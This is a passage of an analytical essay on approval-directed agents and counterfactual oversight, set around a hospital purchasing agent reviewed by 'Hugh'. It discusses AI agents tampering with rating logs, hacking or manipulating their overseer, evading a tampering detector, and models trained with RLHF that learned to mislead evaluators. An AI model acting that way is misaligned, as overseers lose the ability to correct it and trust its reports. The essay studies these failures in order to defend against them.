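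More reviews would not necessarily help. If the agent buys the update and the coin comes up heads, Hugh's judgment is 0.1, but the database stores 1 and training treats 1 as the right answer. The review that could show whether the agent should predict Hugh's judgment or the recorded rating therefore favors the recorded rating.

Ordinary errors in the log also favor learning the recorded rating. Suppose the review form stores a 1 whenever Hugh leaves the rating blank, which happens in five of his first 1,000 reviews. A predictor of the stored number can learn that blanks become 1s, while a predictor of Hugh's judgment has to treat the five entries as noise. If the two predictors start out equally likely and the first gives each of these entries ten times the probability that the second does, the five entries shift the odds to 100,000 to 1 in favor of the first.

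The designers can repair the form and have Hugh copy his ratings into a notebook. If they correct the database against the notebook, the agent would have to alter both to earn a false 1. This is an improvement, but the agent's target is still a recorded rating rather than Hugh's judgment. How much that difference matters depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only choose between two glove suppliers, for example, never faces the decision in the last row.

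### When an action raises every rating

Christiano says on Arbital that Arthur, the approval-directed agent that learns from examples, would not try to manipulate Hugh's judgments, unlike AIXI, the idealized agent that seeks reward. A critic replied that Arthur looks like a version of AIXI that seeks only its next reward. On the critic's view, Arthur could learn that seizing the terminal where Hugh enters approval would earn it the top rating.

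Christiano's defense depends on Hugh also rating actions that Arthur did not take. Christiano imagines an action X that would raise all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, though Hugh always rates another action, Y, 0.1 higher than X. Suppose Hugh would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6. An agent that compares the rating X gets if it does X with the rating Y gets if it does Y will choose X, because 0.7 is higher than 0.6. Arthur instead predicts both ratings using the same expectation about its own behavior. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that it will do X, it expects ratings of 0.56 for X and 0.66 for Y. Y stays 0.1 ahead whatever Arthur expects to do, so Arthur gains nothing by raising every rating.

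This defense fails if an action changes the order of the ratings. Suppose Arthur can either do nothing or hack Hugh, with these results:

| | Rating for doing nothing | Rating for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An AIXI that looks one step ahead expects 0.9 for doing nothing and 1.0 for hacking Hugh, so it hacks him. Arthur's choice depends on the probability it assigns to its own hacking of Hugh. At 10%, it expects 0.82 for doing nothing and 0.19 for hacking, so it does nothing. At 90%, it expects 0.18 and 0.91, so it hacks. The switch comes at about 47%, and both above and below that point Arthur's expectation about itself is self-fulfilling. Christiano acknowledged that some lower-level part of the agent would have to determine which outcome occurs.

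Christiano warns on Arbital that someone other than Hugh might exploit this by entering ratings, which could influence Arthur as soon as it expected them. In the worst case, Arthur's changed behavior would give that person the access needed to enter the ratings.

Christiano put more weight on two other protections. The agent should choose from a small set of actions, so that no single action is likely to amount to a takeover. Hugh should also rate each action as he would if the agent had not taken it. Sampled reviews can provide this second protection without requiring the AI to construct another hypothetical. If the coin comes up heads, the system can hold the order back until Hugh's rating is in the log, as the 2016 protocol does with challenged proposals.

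In the software update example, holding the order back removes the disagreement in the last row of the table. On heads, nobody has installed the update when Hugh enters 0.1, so the database stores 0.1. The predicted rating given heads is now 0.1 under both readings, so the agent rejects the update whichever reading it has adopted.

Holding orders back doesn't undo damage from an earlier order that nobody reviewed. Hugh also still has to read the proposal, so the agent still has an incentive to sway him. Christiano notes on Arbital that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

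### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method based on the idea of rating actions that the agent doesn't take. Its motivating example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant could learn to make the user easier to please. Standard reinforcement learning encourages this because the action being rated can also affect the rating.

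Decoupled approval separates the two. The agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses actions in each situation. One version of the method works like this:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, an action a to take and a query k to ask about.
2. It takes a.
3. The supervisor rates k. The agent receives this rating, δ(k), plus a corruption c if a has tampered with the feedback.
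4. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ by αd∇log π(k), where d is the rating as the agent received it, π(k) is the probability of k and α sets the speed of learning.

The last step is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes highly rated actions more likely. The main assumption is that the corruption adds the same amount to the rating whatever the query was, as X did when it raised all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the average adjustment is proportional to

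E[δ(k)∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The expected value of ∇log π(k) is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1. The second term therefore vanishes, and on average training changes the policy just as it would without tampering.

Suppose, for example, that honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. The agent does each half the time. In standard training, work receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, half the queries about each action receive the extra 10. Ratings then average 6 for work and 5 for tampering, so the agent learns to work.

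Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the rating, so the agent can change the rating by pushing the blocks. The main task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

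| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
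| Direct access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by tampering, so its 6% probably reflects accidental contact with the blocks. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement over standard training came with the switch to approval, which these agents optimized one step at a time. Without decoupling, agents trained on approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not seek the blocks out.

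The detector caught all of the tampering by an earlier agent, but the agent that trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. This agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The experiment tested the method under easier conditions than a hospital would. A neural network trained on the true rewards gave the approval, and it could rate a query at each of roughly 100 million steps. Hugh would give far fewer and less reliable ratings. He would also have to judge orders that the agent had not placed, without seeing how they turned out.

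The assumption about corruption is also strong, and Uesato and colleagues think it will often fail in practice. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise ratings only for queries about those same actions. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p. The average rating is then 10p for a query about tampering and 1 for a query about work, so training favors tampering when p exceeds 10% and work when p is lower. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that a weaker guarantee might hold while such actions are rare enough. The hacking example has a similar threshold, where the agent's current tendency to tamper also determines what it does next.

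The software update breaks the assumption differently, because it replaces ratings instead of adding to them. If the damage lasted for only one rating, each query under decoupling would earn (1 − p)δ(k) + p on average, which narrows the gaps between the options while preserving their order. But the update stays installed, so every later rating is 1 and the agent can learn nothing more from Hugh.

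### What training on the log produces

Even when decoupled approval pushes the policy in the right direction, the ratings don't fully determine what the trained agent will do in new situations. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent trained with checks that prevented tampering could still have an incentive to tamper afterward.

An oracle that minimizes its real error differs in the same way from one that minimizes the reported error. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Christiano observed that an oracle that hacked its way to a perfect score would no longer receive corrections, but neither would a system that interfered with training in some other way or copied itself to another computer. On this view, confusing a judgment with its record is one case of the general problem of inner alignment. Dai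 concluded, while discussing a related failure, that researchers should probably try to solve the general problem instead of blocking one failure at a time.

That is a sensible research strategy, but it weakens the case for records. If both readings fit the log, the designers have to rely on how training generalizes, and they learn little about that from more ratings of ordinary orders. The uncertainty also weakens the most pessimistic conclusion. Christiano notes on Arbital that agents selected for earning reported approval in tests need not maximize it elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximize their reproductive fitness. An agent that learned from the log may therefore pursue Hugh's judgment, the stored number, or something else that correlated with both during training.

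### Approving the reasoning as well as the action

Christiano's other reply is to apply approval to the agent's thinking as well. In the simplest design, only Arthur's final action depends on approval, and Arthur may pursue goals internally to predict Hugh's ratings. An internally approval-directed Arthur also chooses its calculations because Hugh would rate them highly. Christiano argues on Arbital that such an agent would not exploit errors in Hugh's ratings. It would reject an action that earned reported approval without real approval, because Hugh would not approve of its reasons.

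Suppose the purchasing agent considers the calculation "search for products that alter the ratings database". Hugh would rate this step badly, so the agent never runs the search or finds the update. Rating the step is better than rating only the purchase because Hugh can do it before anything has touched the database, while his judgment and the stored number still agree.

The agent could also come across the update without doing anything suspicious. It might predict a rating for every piece of software in a supplier's catalogue, and the update would get the highest, 1.0. To stop the purchase, Hugh would have to see that the prediction is high because of what the update does to the database, and for that he would need a readable account of the agent's reasons.

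An agent also cannot base every internal step on approval. A program moves data from one register to another because that is its next instruction, and it could not first work out whether Hugh approved without moving more data. Christiano answers that people can choose low-level rules that tend to produce approved behavior, as programmers already do for systems that pursue goals. He expects trouble if developers instead search for a capable agent by testing black boxes, because this gives them little control over the agent's internal reasoning and little data about approval. Christiano thought the most important question to pursue next was probably whether an intelligent agent could be approval-directed without becoming goal-directed on the inside.

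### Searching for plans that fool the grader

Even if the agent learns to predict Hugh's judgment instead of the stored number, an objection Alex Turner raised in 2022 would still apply. He considers designs in which a grader evaluates plans proposed by an actor whose main motivation is to get a high grade. Such an actor has a reason to find plans that the grader overrates. Turner stresses that this problem has nothing to do with tampering with a physical record. If the grade were how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, the actor would still look for plans that would fool Einstein.

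Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about whether his mother would judge him hard-working, so he benefits from learning what she fails to notice, while the other cares about working hard and gains nothing from knowing this. Turner thought it about 95% likely that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% likely even if the grader was somewhat smarter.

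The danger depends on how many options the agent searches. If one order in a million is worded so that Hugh badly overrates it, an agent choosing between two orders will almost never encounter such an order. An agent that searches ten million orders will find ten on average, and it will choose one of them because they have the highest predicted ratings. Turner agrees that the problem should be manageable when there are few possible actions, but he expects serious trouble if an action can be as open-ended as three paragraphs of English.

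His objection does not apply to every use of ratings. He distinguishes an agent whose purpose is to earn high grades from one whose habits were shaped by grades during training, which may end up with a different goal. The objection does apply to counterfactual oversight in its original form, which predicts the rating of each option and takes the highest. Designers could instead use the sampled ratings to train a policy directly. That avoids an explicit search for the highest predicted rating, but it does not determine what goals the policy has learned.

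Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made this point in reply. Trainers who try to make an agent value diamonds might accidentally reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, and the agent could then pursue pictures just as hard. Shah also argued that a grader need not be perfect, as long as the agent can't find and exploit its mistakes. This is a fair answer to the claim that grading is uniquely hopeless, but it doesn't repair the argument from records. In Shah's example, as in the hospitals, the training signal fits both what the designers meant and something that merely accompanied it.

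### An overseer inside the agent

A more recent defense concerns whose judgment the agent uses, and when. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, starts from the researcher Abram Demski's 2018 discussion of an easy and a hard problem of wireheading, which means obtaining a reward signal without doing what it was supposed to reward. In the easy problem, an agent that maximizes the output of its utility function edits the function to give a higher number. The remedy is for the agent to evaluate plans with its current function, which usually gives a low score to plans to edit it.

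In the hard problem, an agent maximizes a human's evaluation and therefore manipulates the human. The analogous remedy is to have the current human evaluate the plan. Hugh might be enthusiastic after being brainwashed, but he rejects the idea now. The software update likewise gets 0.1, because the test uses Hugh's opinion before the purchase, not the number that will appear afterwards.

No person could do all this evaluating. Byrnes estimates that useful AI work would probably require billions or trillions of evaluations, of plans written in terms of a world-model that people can't read. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for Hugh, which might differ from the real one. The substitute might also lack the knowledge to judge technical plans that Hugh would not understand. Christiano's main answer to both difficulties was to train successive AI systems with help from earlier ones.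 Byrnes does not expect this to work well.

Byrnes finds a more encouraging precedent in human pride. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The trick might impress the real Hugh later, but when Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan seems bad to him. Byrnes attributes this to an innate reward in the human brain. Other motives can outweigh that reward, and the effect depends on what Alex believes about Hugh, whether or not it's true.

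The example is good evidence that an intelligent agent can care about someone's judgment and not just its outward signs. It does not show that training on a log of ratings would produce such an agent, and Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a way of building safe AI. A commenter also worried that if the imagined approval drifts from what is actually good, no feedback will correct it.

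Sampled reviews could provide some of that feedback, since the agent could regularly compare its imagined Hugh with the real Hugh's ratings. But those ratings still reach the agent through the database. If the software update fills the log with 1s, the agent should conclude that the log no longer reflects Hugh's opinion and leave its imagined Hugh unchanged. To do that, it must represent Hugh's judgment separately in its model and treat each stored number as evidence about it. The agent can't work out what that judgment is from the numbers alone.

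## Can a real reviewer stand in for an idealized one?

If every rating in the log is exactly what Hugh thought, the predictor learns his real judgment, but the designers wanted V(a), the judgment he would reach on reflection. The difference between the two judgments depends on how much reflection a good rating needs and whether Hugh can do it.

### Knowing what the AI knows

Christiano argues on Arbital that Hugh must know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more", to rate its action well enough to guide it. In his example of two boxes and a diamond prize, Hugh has to identify the better bet, not find the diamond.

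Let e be the AI's evidence and h Hugh's, and suppose Hugh rates box A by the probability he gives to the diamond being inside it. If h includes all of e, and Hugh reasons from it as the AI does, then

E[P(A | h) | e] = P(A | e).

An AI that thinks box A is 70% likely to hold the diamond therefore expects Hugh's rating of A to average 0.7, whatever else he finds out. The average is the same even if he opens both boxes and rates A either 1 or 0, so predicting his rating is as good as predicting where the diamond is.

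The equation fails if Hugh lacks some of the AI's evidence. Suppose a scratch on a lid tells the AI that the diamond is 90% likely to be in box B. The scratch means nothing to Hugh, so he relies on the labels and gives box A a 60% chance. The AI correctly predicts ratings of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, opens A, and finds the diamond one time in ten.

How much Hugh needs to reflect therefore depends on the AI. Keeping up with a particular AI is a finite task, unlike judging a whole future, and Christiano proposes that people do it in the real world with help from AI systems. He thinks this moves the design from "very speculative" to "something we could literally build today".

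### Reflection as a procedure

At the hospitals, a page of instructions could replace "upon reflection". Hugh gets the file on the order, eight hours, a search engine, an AI assistant and a pharmacist he can call. Whatever he enters at the end of the day is the rating. To predict it, the AI needs only a good model of how such days turn out, not a general concept of reflection.

Wei Dai doubted that approval-direction avoids the problem this easily. The system still has to learn or be told what "considered it at length" means, and it needs a model of the present human as the starting point. He wasn't sure this is much more robust than inferring what people want from their behavior. Someone replied that the system only has to imitate the approval the person would give after reflection, without locating the person, and that ordinary training should be enough for this.

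The reply works for sampled reviews because the reflection in the training examples really happened. Dai's objection then applies to the designers, who have to choose whether a reviewer gets eight hours or eighty, and whether that reviewer is a pharmacist or a lawyer. They can't determine from the ratings whether they chose well.

Longer reflection also means fewer reviews. Suppose the hospitals can pay for 4,000 hours of reviewing a month, or about 25 full-time staff. If each review takes an hour, they get 4,000 reviews, and if none of those finds a bad order, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.075% of orders are bad. If each review takes a 40-hour week, they get only 100, and the limit rises to about 3%. Christiano had something like the week-long version in mind, with people and existing AI systems working together. On Arbital, he lists "limited reflection" among his concerns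 and calls it a big open question whether such a process would leave a person well enough informed.

### What the file leaves out

Hugh never sees the agent's decision as the agent represents it. He reads a translation into human terms, such as "10,000 boxes of gloves, new supplier, 15% cheaper". Programmers can write that translation for products and prices, but not for a pattern that the agent found by itself in two million delivery records and that nobody has named. If the agent prefers a supplier because of such a pattern, Hugh lacks information that the agent used. To give it to him, someone would have to find the pattern in the agent's model and express it in human terms, which is ontology identification again.

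A real reviewer who is smarter than the AI may still fall short of an idealized one. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent A that produces an output y and receives a reward B(y) from an overseer, B, who cares about the true value U(y). The reward gives A the right incentive if B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make. But even if B is smarter, A may have had thoughts while producing y that never occurred to B.

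Suppose A has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid correctly. It solves the whole puzzle and hands over a few rows. B can solve the puzzle too, but it may find a different solution, in which case it can't tell whether A's rows belong to any solution. In another example, A has to produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If B can't detect hidden messages, it has to give every picture the same score, and A has no reason to leave the messages out.

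As a commenter on Arbital pointed out, the Sudoku example differs from the pictures because the agent can prove its rows are good by showing the rest of the grid, and B can reward it for doing so. A short proof can show that a picture is not clean, but not that it is, so B somehow has to elicit the arguments against the picture. Hospital orders are more like the pictures, because one document can prove that a supplier uses forced labor, but no document can prove that nothing is wrong with the supplier.

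B could look at A's reasoning as well as its output. That would give B the missing information, provided B understands how A's mind is organized.

### The human simulator

Christiano and colleagues ask what a model learns when people train it to answer questions about things they can't check. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or alters the camera, can produce a reassuring video. The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

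Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person, and the training cases exclude such videos. If the people who label the cases make any mistakes, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

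Christiano and colleagues consider it a failure if training produces a human simulator. In counterfactual oversight, the predictor is supposed to be a human simulator, since its whole job is to estimate what Hugh would say after reading the file. This means the design doesn't need an agreed translation between the AI's concepts and Hugh's, but also that accurate prediction gives no protection when Hugh is wrong.

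### Twenty-four honest mistakes

Suppose the cheap gloves have a coating that slowly weakens in the disinfectant the hospitals use. The gloves pass the standard inspection, and nobody on the staff knows about the weakness. The agent also forecasts demand for antibiotics, and from years of records it has learned that wards using these gloves have more infections five weeks later.

About 2,000 of the agent's 100,000 monthly orders are for gloves. At a review probability of 0.1%, Hugh reviews about two of these a month, or 24 a year. He spends a day on each, reading the certificates and calling the pharmacist, and enters 0.9. If he knew about the coating, he would enter 0.1. Nobody has altered the log or tried to persuade him, and everything in the file is true.

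The predictor estimates Hugh's rating at 0.9 and is right every time. If the loss is 1 minus the rating, the average loss estimated from the reviews is 0.1 on these orders, while an informed Hugh would put it at 0.9. More reviews would not help. Even if Hugh reviewed all 24,000 glove orders a year, the estimate would still be 0.1, with no sampling error. Postponing the reviews until the infections appear would help only if someone connected the infections with the gloves rather than with a dozen other possible causes.

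The agent's search for high ratings makes such mistakes more common. Suppose 20 suppliers offer gloves, and two of them have cut their prices by using the weak coating. Hugh prefers the cheapest gloves that pass inspection, so the agent always buys from one of those two. A flaw that affects 10% of suppliers then affects every order. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do alignment research, optimization pressure concentrates their mistakes among the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

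Hugh could ask a reporter whether the gloves will harm patients. A direct translator would answer yes, while a human simulator would answer no because Hugh would conclude that from the file. The staff can't tell which kind of reporter they have by testing it on questions they can already answer.

Even a direct translator answers only the questions that people think of. In an online discussion of this problem, a researcher imagined a robot surgeon that turns a dog into its mirror image. The owner asks whether the dog is healthy, and every organ is healthy. The dog then starves, because its reversed biology can't use any food on Earth.

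### Could Hugh reject whatever he doesn't understand?

Dai asked Christiano why an overseer could not simply give a low rating to any action whose rationale is unclear. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an agent under this rule would never take them. In an interview he gave the example of an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. Always refusing such advice would permanently rule out much of what AI could do.

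Christiano also doubted that the rule is clear enough to apply. Any action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that he doesn't, and he can't rule out consequences he has never thought of. Hugh can't rule them out even for the glove order, which he seems to understand completely.

Dai then suggested that the overseer ask how much he would approve of the action if it had been his own idea. People also approve plans that have effects they didn't foresee, so the agent might do no worse than its overseer. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves usually understand why those decisions work, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. An AI's proposal may come from such a search.

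This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, as Christiano partly conceded. People often trust a plan because similar plans have gone well, and he thought this kind of reasoning was too important to give up. But it brings back the danger even if the overseer never waits to see how the plan turns out. Hugh's confidence in the cheap gloves, after two years of orders without an obvious problem, is an example.

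### Three hopes for assisted review

Christiano proposes to fix this by giving the reviewer AI assistants that help find and weigh faults, as in the 2016 protocol. *Concrete approval-directed agents* bases the case for this on three hopes, which he calls explicability, efficacy and soundness.

Explicability means that AI systems can explain their choices nearly as well as they make them, though explaining may take longer. More strictly, they must be able to learn good behavior from feedback on their explanations alone. The purchasing agent would have to say that the gloves weaken in disinfectant, or at least that infections rise in the wards that use them.

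Efficacy means that Hugh, with his assistants, can judge a proposal as if he were as smart as they are. Hugh could achieve this trivially by passing on whatever an assistant tells him, so Christiano requires that Hugh and his assistants learn to evaluate explanations without any outside source of correct answers. Hugh can train the assistants however he likes, but the direction has to come from his own choices.

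Soundness means the agent can't learn to find bad proposals that survive every criticism, such as a proposal that impairs Hugh's judgment as soon as he reads it. By running the reviews, people can see which attacks work and correct the procedure, but this doesn't help if a single successful attack would be catastrophic. Christiano separates attacks that people can recover from, such as a lie that another assistant rebuts, from those they can't, such as a threat to the reviewer. He wrote that it was unclear how robust his proposal would be once AI systems are significantly more intelligent than their users.

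Explicability and efficacy pose no difficulty when Hugh can let the agent do a task and see whether it succeeded. They matter when people can't recognize success, when results take years, or when a trial would give the agent a chance to interfere with the evaluation.

Five years later Christiano and colleagues looked for a case that would defeat assisted review even if the assistants were safe and honest, and found one in the way AI systems learn. Training adjusts a network towards whatever predicts well, whereas assistants who explain things to people can add only ideas that people can follow. There is no reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The purchasing agent's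 forecast of infections might likewise rest on 10,000 small correlations, none of which means "the coating is weak".

They then considered using a search procedure to find whatever model of the world predicts best, and letting people adopt it. In the worst case, that model has no concepts for familiar things such as diamonds and robbers, and people who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was safe. Someone would still have to work out which parts of the new model correspond to the diamond, so assistance does not remove the need for ontology identification.

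This argument shows that assisted review isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail at a hospital, because Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can think of any plausible case that defeats it. They were unsure whether ontology identification accounted for 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty in getting AI systems to report what they know.

A more ordinary problem is that the assistants may all miss the same thing. Suppose each of ten assistants has a 50% chance of overlooking the coating. If their mistakes are independent, all ten overlook it about one time in 1,000, but if they are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, all ten overlook it half the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's.

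### A real overseer with hypothetical help

An assisted Hugh is real in the sense that counterfactual oversight requires, because he carries out the review and enters a number that can prove the predictor wrong. But the hospitals give him assistants to get a judgment closer to V(a), and they stop adding more when the money or time runs out. The assisted reviewer is therefore a partial implementation of an idealized overseer.

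Some of the help Hugh gets is still hypothetical. If the challenger in the 2016 protocol seldom objects, nearly all of the assistants' proposals are accepted on predicted approval alone. Hugh did give a verdict on the glove order, but most of the steps that led him to it depend on reviews that never took place.

Designers can test how much the help changes Hugh's mind by having him rate some orders alone and having an assisted panel rate the same ones. Large differences would show that Hugh's unaided ratings are a poor substitute for considered ones. Small differences would be weaker evidence that his ratings are a good substitute, since the panel may not know about the coating either.

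### Models that learned to convince their evaluators

The best-known experiment on sincere but mistaken reviewers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to get high scores from a reward model that imitates human ratings. The experiment used two small language models. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

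Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with one of two reward models, one imitating people who had judged similar arguments and the other imitating the preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests. They then drew 250 questions at random for each task and asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students to judge the outputs, without telling them whether each output came from before or after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten minutes for each program, and both groups earned more for correct judgments.

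| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

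Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, but a developer who trusted these randomly sampled, sincere reviews would have concluded that the models were improving.

Carelessness does not explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

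The time limits make the result less general, since a reviewer in counterfactual oversight could take days. For the reading task, the correct answers came from three to five people without a time limit, so the experiment partly compares hurried judgment with reflection. However, giving more time to the people who supply the training data may not be enough. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit either, and evaluators still accepted 24 points more of the wrong answers afterwards.

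Wen and colleagues also tried to find out whether the programming model represented its wrong programs as wrong. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect those programs. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On the model trained with human-like feedback, the probe did little better than guessing. It may have looked for the wrong signal, or a model this small may not have represented its programs as wrong. In that case, even a perfect direct translator could not have reported the errors.

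### What assistance did for human judges

Later experiments tested whether AI help makes reviewers more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to judge the answers of a model they knew was usually right. In the first study, 192 participants discussed difficult two-choice questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them gave no overall advantage but made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

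In the second study, participants checked the model's long answers online, and one group also had the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Almost any practical version of reflection would include an hour of searching online, so this finding casts some doubt on the idea that more reflection brings Hugh closer to V(a).

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment with more hopeful results, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. They concluded that the participants probably benefited from knowledge the model lacked. On factual questions, participants were less likely to answer correctly when they continued the conversation beyond one exchange. Someone who answers when they know and otherwise defers to the model can outperform both the model and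 unaided people without catching the model in a subtle mistake, and that advantage shrinks as models learn more.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, got better results by using human verdicts only where an AI rater had low confidence. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI rater, which had a search engine, judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of its verdicts that agreed. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were correct more often than the AI, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

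Help from the AI rater then raised it to 91.3%, which implies that assisted people judged about 85% of the 280 sentences correctly. People became more accurate when they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, but they relied on the AI too much when they also saw its verdict and confidence.

Sampled reviews look less promising on the remaining 1,638 sentences. The overall figures imply that the AI judged about 92% of them correctly and the human majority about 82%, so the AI was right more often when the two disagreed. A coin flip would send some of these sentences to human reviewers, and training on their verdicts would teach the AI to repeat their mistakes. But without it, nobody would see the roughly 125 sentences that the AI confidently misjudged.

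The best form of help also changed over time. As the raters gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. So the hospitals would have to keep testing whether Hugh's assistants still help him, using orders whose correct ratings they know from another source.

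## What happens when no real review can take place?

Counterfactual oversight needs an overseer for as long as the system runs. In Arbital's *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano acknowledges that this becomes a problem once the overseer can no longer do the job, and he looks for a way to do without one. Even when Hugh misjudged the gloves, the predictor had a real rating to predict. After Hugh's death it would have none, and the agent would still have 100,000 decisions a month to make.

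### Death, succession and decline

Suppose Hugh dies in March, and in November a supplier offers masks made of a material that came on the market in August. The coin can still come up heads, but nobody is there to review the order. The agent has to predict what Hugh would say if he had lived until November, which depends on what he would have read and heard in the meantime. This hypothetical departs less from reality than the idealized overseer in V, because it doesn't make Hugh any wiser. But his judgment is just as impossible to observe, so no rating will ever correct the agent if it is wrong about him. The guarantee in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* also no longer holds, because every new decision comes after the last reviewed order.

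The hospitals can appoint a successor, Irene, and resume the reviews. The designers then have to decide whose rating the agent should predict. An agent designed to predict whatever rating someone enters would follow anyone who stole Hugh's password, while one designed to predict Hugh's rating would ignore a properly appointed successor. Having the agent predict the legitimate overseer's rating avoids both mistakes, but it then needs a concept of legitimacy, and a thief's ratings can look just like Irene's.

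Hugh might also stay in his post after illness has impaired his judgment. This would be worse than if he stopped rating, because the agent would be trained on his faulty ratings. Suppose Hugh would rate an order 0.2 if he were well, but he now rates everything 0.9. The designers want the agent to predict 0.2, but training would treat that prediction as a large error and move it toward 0.9.

### Decisions that end or outrun the reviews

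An order can also remove its own reviewer. Suppose the agent considers a contract that hands purchasing to an outside firm and abolishes Hugh's post. Under the coin procedure, the agent acts at once and the file goes out for review afterwards, when nobody is left to read it. The agent must predict how Hugh would rate the contract if he still had his job. If the agent instead waits for Hugh's rating before acting, as in the 2016 protocol, he can review the contract, but only when the coin selects it. Otherwise the agent still relies on a prediction, and if it wrongly predicts approval, no later review can correct the mistake.

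In an emergency, reviews continue but arrive too late. Suppose an epidemic disrupts supplies for one week, in which the agent makes about 23,000 decisions. At a review probability of 0.001%, there is a 79% chance that none is reviewed. Even at 0.1%, which gives about 23 reviews, a reviewer who takes two weeks to answer can't help in time. Throughout the week, the agent has to guess how Hugh would judge orders in conditions where he has never judged any. Christiano acknowledges on Arbital that a system needs frequent oversight to respond quickly to such changes.

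### Asking what Bob would say

These cases might not matter for a strong enough predictor. It could estimate what Bob would say if he had trained as an overseer, as Christiano suggests on Arbital. Christiano thinks this would not change the details much, and says he assumes real consultations only to be conservative.

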